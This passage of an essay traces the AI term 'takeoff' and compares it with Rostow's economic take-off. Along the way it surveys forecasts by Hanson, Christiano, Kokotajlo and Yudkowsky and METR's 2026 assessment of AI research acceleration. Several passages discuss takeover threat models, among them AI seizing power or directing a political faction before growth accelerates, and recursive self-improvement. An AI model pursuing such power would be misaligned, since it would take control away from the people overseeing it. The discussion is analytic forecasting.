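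### Three possible origins

The word could plausibly have reached the Extropians list in three ways. One is direct borrowing, where somebody who knew Rostow's theory applied his term to AI. If that happened, the early texts should mention Rostow or use his other terms, such as "preconditions" or "self-sustained growth", and an economist would be a likely first user.

Another possibility is indirect borrowing, in which people who had never read Rostow picked up "take-off" from economists, who had made it an everyday word for growth that suddenly speeds up. The early texts would then not cite Rostow, but they should use the word in discussions of economic growth, to mean something like a change in its rate.

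The third possibility is that writers on AI took the word directly from flight, independently of Rostow. If so, their early uses of it should describe minds or machines before economies, and should appear alongside other aviation terms.

People's explanations of the word may not settle whether it came from Rostow. In 2008 Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur, proposed renaming the Singularity "The Takeoff" because, he said, "singularity" confused people who knew its mathematical meaning and conveyed nothing to those who didn't. In *Better word than "singularity"* he described a takeoff as a "departure from the ground into a whole new realm", with a sudden acceleration. He added that students of the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs.

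This supports an origin in flight less strongly than it seems to, because economists, including Kuznets, explained Rostow's term in the same way. Hagen, in a passage that Deaver quotes, wrote of Rostow's stages that "an airplane leaves the ground in such a sequence." Rostow's own metaphor came from flight, so anyone who borrowed it could also have explained it with an airplane. Templeton also wrote his post ten years after Vinge's message, so it is better evidence of how people understood the word than of where Vinge found it.

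Citations are a little more informative. Rostow is not in the reference lists of Vinge's 1993 essay and 2005 talk, or in that of *Creating Friendly AI*, all by early users of the word or people who soon became users. None of the fifteen messages that Hanson selected from the 1998 discussion mentions Rostow either. Vinge's 2005 list includes a paper on trends in world population and economic indices, so he was willing to cite work on growth when he thought it relevant.

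But a missing citation is weak evidence. The 1993 essay doesn't use "takeoff", so we wouldn't expect it to cite a source for the word. People rarely cite sources in emails, especially for a common English word. The check also covers only those three lists and fifteen messages, not the bibliographies of Good's paper, the FOOM book or *Superintelligence*. A reference to Rostow in Bostrom's book would show that a later author had noticed the resemblance, but not where the word came from in 1998.

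The early wording is stronger evidence, and it makes direct borrowing from Rostow unlikely. The first known users were a writer on AI and a mathematician, and they applied "takeoff" to the growth of intelligence. Hanson, the economist in the discussion, was the person most likely to know Rostow's term. He was asking about sudden growth in the world economy, where an economist might be expected to say "take-off", but he wrote "explosive growth".

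Yudkowsky's term "self-sustaining" recalls Rostow's "self-sustained growth", but this is probably a coincidence. On 18 September Yudkowsky mentioned that he had already defined the term in his messages on how AI would become superhuman. He was describing a program that improves itself without further human help, and he had been writing about whether each improvement could "sustain the reaction", which suggests a nuclear chain reaction.

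*Creating Friendly AI* contains more of the flight vocabulary we would expect if "takeoff" was coined independently of Rostow. It recommends a "flight recorder", a record of everything that goes into an AI, so that its programmers can reconstruct its state at any moment. It also describes a "controlled ascent" feature, which saves and suspends the AI if its improvement suddenly accelerates. These terms date from 2001, three years after the first known "takeoff", but they show that Yudkowsky was thinking of AI development as a flight. "Hard" and "soft" may also come from flight, since people describe landings with both words. But economists also speak of soft landings, so the adjectives don't rule out a route through economics.

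Indirect borrowing is harder to rule out. By the 1990s Rostow's term had spread well beyond his readers. A social-science dictionary has an entry for *take-off point* that traces the idea to him, but it dates his book to 1953 and gets the names of his stages wrong, so a word can evidently circulate widely while the theory behind it is forgotten. Templeton thought that most people already knew "takeoff" as a metaphor. If Rostow helped to make it one, he could have influenced Yudkowsky and Vinge without their having heard of him. No document from 1998 can show whether they borrowed the word indirectly or came up with a fresh metaphor, because they would have written the same sentences either way.

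None of the works discussed here claims that the AI term derives from Rostow. The first uses seem unlikely to have been borrowed directly from him. The simplest explanation is that Yudkowsky and Vinge used an ordinary English word with a familiar image.

The economic vocabulary came later. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paper and treats self-improvement as "cognitive reinvestment". More recently, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses "takeoff" for rapid growth driven by automation, with indicators such as energy use and how far production can run without human labour. This use is much closer to Rostow's subject than anything Vinge wrote in 1998. An economist who uses the word this way today may well have Rostow in mind, but the AI term was already more than a decade old when the economic vocabulary appeared.

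## How far the two ideas of takeoff match

Rostow's idea has two possible counterparts in AI forecasting, one about what AI systems can do and the other about world output. None of the forecasters cited here compared their definitions with his. The entries in the table come from the writers themselves, but matching them up requires interpretation.

| | Rostow's take-off | AI takeoff as a rise in capability | AI takeoff as a rise in world output |
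|---|---|---|---|
| What takes off | A national economy | One AI system, or AI in general | The world economy |
| Threshold | Investment above 10% of income, a fast-growing manufacturing sector, and institutions that keep growth going | AI about as capable as people, or able to design better AI | Output that doubles within a few years |
| Engine | Reinvested profits and a succession of leading sectors | Research ability reinvested in better AI | Machines that replace labour and help to make more machines |
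| Duration | Two or three decades | Minutes to centuries, depending on the author | Usually years |
| What follows | Steady growth | AI far beyond human ability | Steady growth at a faster rate, or continued acceleration |
| Do others catch up? | Later countries take off in turn | Yudkowsky doubted it, Hanson expected it | The question doesn't arise for the world as a whole |

The two ideas are most alike in what drives growth, since Rostow's factories helped to pay for more factories and Good's machine designs better machines. But Rostow's process needed a supply of new industries as the old ones slowed down, whereas Good's process improves the designer itself.

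The economic version of AI takeoff is even closer to Rostow's idea. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a loop in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. Normally the loop weakens because new machines need workers, and the workforce doesn't grow with the number of machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears, and standard growth models typically predict explosive growth.

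Rostow's arithmetic uses the Harrod-Domar formula, in which output is proportional to capital. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes AI-driven growth in the same way. If better technology cut the capital-output ratio from 3.5 to 0.5, investing 10% of income would produce growth of 20% a year instead of 2.9%. The growth rate stays constant if the ratio does, as in Rostow's compound interest, and rises for as long as the ratio keeps falling.

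What follows an AI takeoff depends on whether capital runs into diminishing returns. Suppose output is A × K^α, where K is capital, A is productivity and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If a society invests a share s of its output, then

growth rate of capital = s × A × K^(α − 1)

The growth rate stays constant if α is exactly 1, falls as capital accumulates if α is below 1, and rises without limit if α is above 1. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a "knife edge" and argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on it. But growth slows only gradually when α is just below 1. With α at 0.9, the growth rate halves only after capital has grown a thousandfold, so diminishing returns could allow an enormous expansion before eventually ending a takeoff.

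Others are more likely to catch up when the leader's head start is short compared with the takeoff. A country that industrialized thirty years after Britain could still borrow its techniques and grow rich. Likewise, an AI project six months behind would remain a serious competitor during a ten-year takeoff, but not during a two-day one. This is why the speed of takeoff mattered so much in the FOOM debate.

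### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's history of world growth is the AI-related theory closest to Rostow's subject. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998; figures from the May 2000 revision), Hanson fitted three growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace.

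| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth were 144 times as fast as industry, the economy would double every 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought a change on this scale was likely within a century, if faster modes are possible, and suggested that computers replacing most human labour might cause it.

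That is a lot to conclude from so few transitions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) had given a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. Hanson also tested the later model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It estimated industry's doubling time almost perfectly, at 6.4 years, but predicted 22-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, when the actual growth was 37-fold. The model had put the arrival of industry forty years too late, and Hanson concluded that it was less reliable about dates than about growth rates.

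The model also measures how abrupt each transition was. It combines the old and new modes as

total output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

The switch between modes is sharp when *a* is high and gradual when it is near zero. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Total output grows at a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. When the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one, its weight is 0.4% with farming's value of *a* and 45% with industry's. Hanson explained the difference by saying that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

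The smoother transition in Hanson's model is the Industrial Revolution, which Rostow divided into short national take-offs. Both accounts can be true. If ten economies of equal size each jumped from no growth to 3% a year, one every twenty years, every national take-off would be instantaneous, but world growth would start at 0.3% and take 180 years to reach 3%.

Hanson also had something like a leading sector. He expected a new mode to start as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and suggested science as a candidate. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Like Rostow, he thought that fast-growing activities almost always slow down, but that on rare occasions one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. The 2000 version doesn't cite Rostow, but it does cite a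 1998 paper, "The Geography of Growth Take-Offs", so Hanson had seen the economists' word by then.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff by how suddenly growth speeds up. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which growth never comes close to these rates.

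At today's growth of roughly 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four takes 19%, and doubling in one takes 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore requires the world economy to grow about six times as fast as it does now.

Another problem with the name is that "slow" in "slow takeoff" means smooth, as Raemon complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. A smooth takeoff could bring powerful AI sooner than a sharp one, because developers would start sooner to use each generation of AI to build the next. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard".

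Christiano extended the test to other intervals, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, so it can also be applied to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. There were only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, although the records for that period are sparse.

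The Industrial Revolution, which gave Rostow his model case, is not on the list. World output came to double far more quickly than before, but growth passed through intermediate speeds on the way, so the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this measure.

Rostow's investment arithmetic could never produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although Christiano didn't apply it to Rostow. In a fast takeoff, the time output takes to double falls by more than a factor of four. Raising investment from 5% to 10% of income cuts that time only from about 49 years to 25, so the change would count as slow even if it happened overnight. The answer can differ for income per head, which in Rostow's example goes from no growth to doubling in about fifty years. That would be a fast takeoff if income per head had not doubled in the previous two centuries. Rostow cared mainly about income per head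 and Christiano about total output, and the choice of measure affects whether the same event looks abrupt.

### Losing control before output rises

A few months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was corresponding author for the AI Impacts check, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that output was the wrong thing to watch. He was concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thought it would probably come before growth accelerated.

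Seizing power and speeding up an economy may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, and companies have to design products and build factories. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might be able to direct a political faction. Military conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

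Kokotajlo's main precedent for power shifting before output was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He admitted that the analogy was far from perfect, and it shows only that such a shift can happen. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because he thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies had.

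Kokotajlo wanted to define a slow takeoff by what would help people respond to it. He listed smaller failures that give warning, variety among AI systems, widespread alarm about the risks, progress spread over many projects, and a world already in upheaval. These conditions bear more directly on people's ability to respond than economic output does, but they are as hard to measure as Rostow's institutional framework.

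Yudkowsky's objection was more basic. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said this wasn't his view. He expected growth to stay near 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the AI systems that come just before the most powerful ones. Christiano argued that a slightly less intelligent system would have almost as large an effect on growth, so AI would transform the economy earlier. Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact, as chimpanzees do compared with humans. Regulation could also limit the weaker systems' impact, since designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

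Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers would be. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change in design can produce very general abilities. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles how useful the intermediate AI systems will be. If Yudkowsky is right, though, people will not be able to see an AI takeoff coming from figures for world output.

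### Which objections to Rostow carry over

Habakkuk complained that observers can recognize a take-off only long afterward. Christiano's definition is much more exact than Rostow's, but it also involves a delay. Observers cannot call a takeoff slow until output has doubled over four years, or fast until it has doubled in one year. This delay is less serious than Rostow's because the 19% annual growth needed to double output in four years would be obvious well before the doubling was complete, while Rostow's take-off might raise growth by only one or two percentage points.

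Vague boundaries are a bigger problem for definitions based on capability. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the researcher Tobias Baumann objected that AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others, so there may be no moment when it becomes "human-level". Baumann proposed instead measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. This closely resembles Rostow's description of modern industry expanding from an enclave to dominate the economy, though Baumann was not writing about Rostow.

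Totals can also hide what is happening in particular sectors, as Fishlow found with Rostow's national figures. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point about Christiano's measure. Suppose AI produces 0.2% of world output and its output grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output grows by about 5% in the first year, 20% in the second and 145% in the third. The takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's measure, even though the AI sector has grown at a constant rate.

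Sparse early records weaken the historical comparisons more than the forecasts. Hanson and AI Impacts both relied largely on output estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred the early figures from population. Their findings therefore aren't independent evidence, and the sharpest transitions they found are in the worst-documented period. Records of AI development are far more detailed, but companies keep many of them secret.

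Rostow's take-off failed the test of Kuznets's investment figures, but those figures can't refute the idea of an AI takeoff. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's accounts of takeoff include no prediction about a nation's investment rate, and even the capital-based version could happen without a rise in that rate if each unit of capital produced more. Kuznets's figures do make Rostow's take-offs poor evidence that economies normally change abruptly, so a forecaster who expects a sudden AI takeoff needs some other reason.

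### What current measurements test

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab looks for takeoff in the economic sense. It tracks twelve indicators, mostly from US statistics, including output growth, productivity, interest rates, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and electricity generation. It simulates the values each indicator would likely have if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

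In a mid-2026 version, seven indicators were neutral, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Growth in output and productivity, the most direct measures, was still at recent levels. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years, and the lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so they are weak evidence about recent AI in particular.

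The lab left out the capital-output ratio, a measure that would have interested Rostow. The economist William Nordhaus had suggested that a rising ratio would signal an approaching "economic singularity". The lab agreed that the ratio might rise at first, as companies build machines faster than they can use them to automate work, but expected it to fall eventually as each unit of capital produced more. A change in either direction would therefore be hard to interpret.

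METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. The main public measure is an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

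METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which may not reflect progress on messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the explanation.

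A doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both computing power and better software. If each had contributed equally and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research itself needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling its pace with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

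Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated the initial increase at four to nine times. She thought it might now be about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. On these figures, AI is already contributing strongly to its own development, but a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubles progress. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than discoveries get harder. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

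The assessment also shows how Habakkuk's problem can arise for AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump. The sustained acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because models now score near the top of many of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported later in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

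The Stanford and METR findings are compatible, since AI research can speed up inside a company before national output does. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky could all have expected this delay. Their forecasts diverge later. In Christiano's, world growth must climb towards 19% a year before AI reaches its most powerful form, while in Yudkowsky's it could stay near 5% until then.
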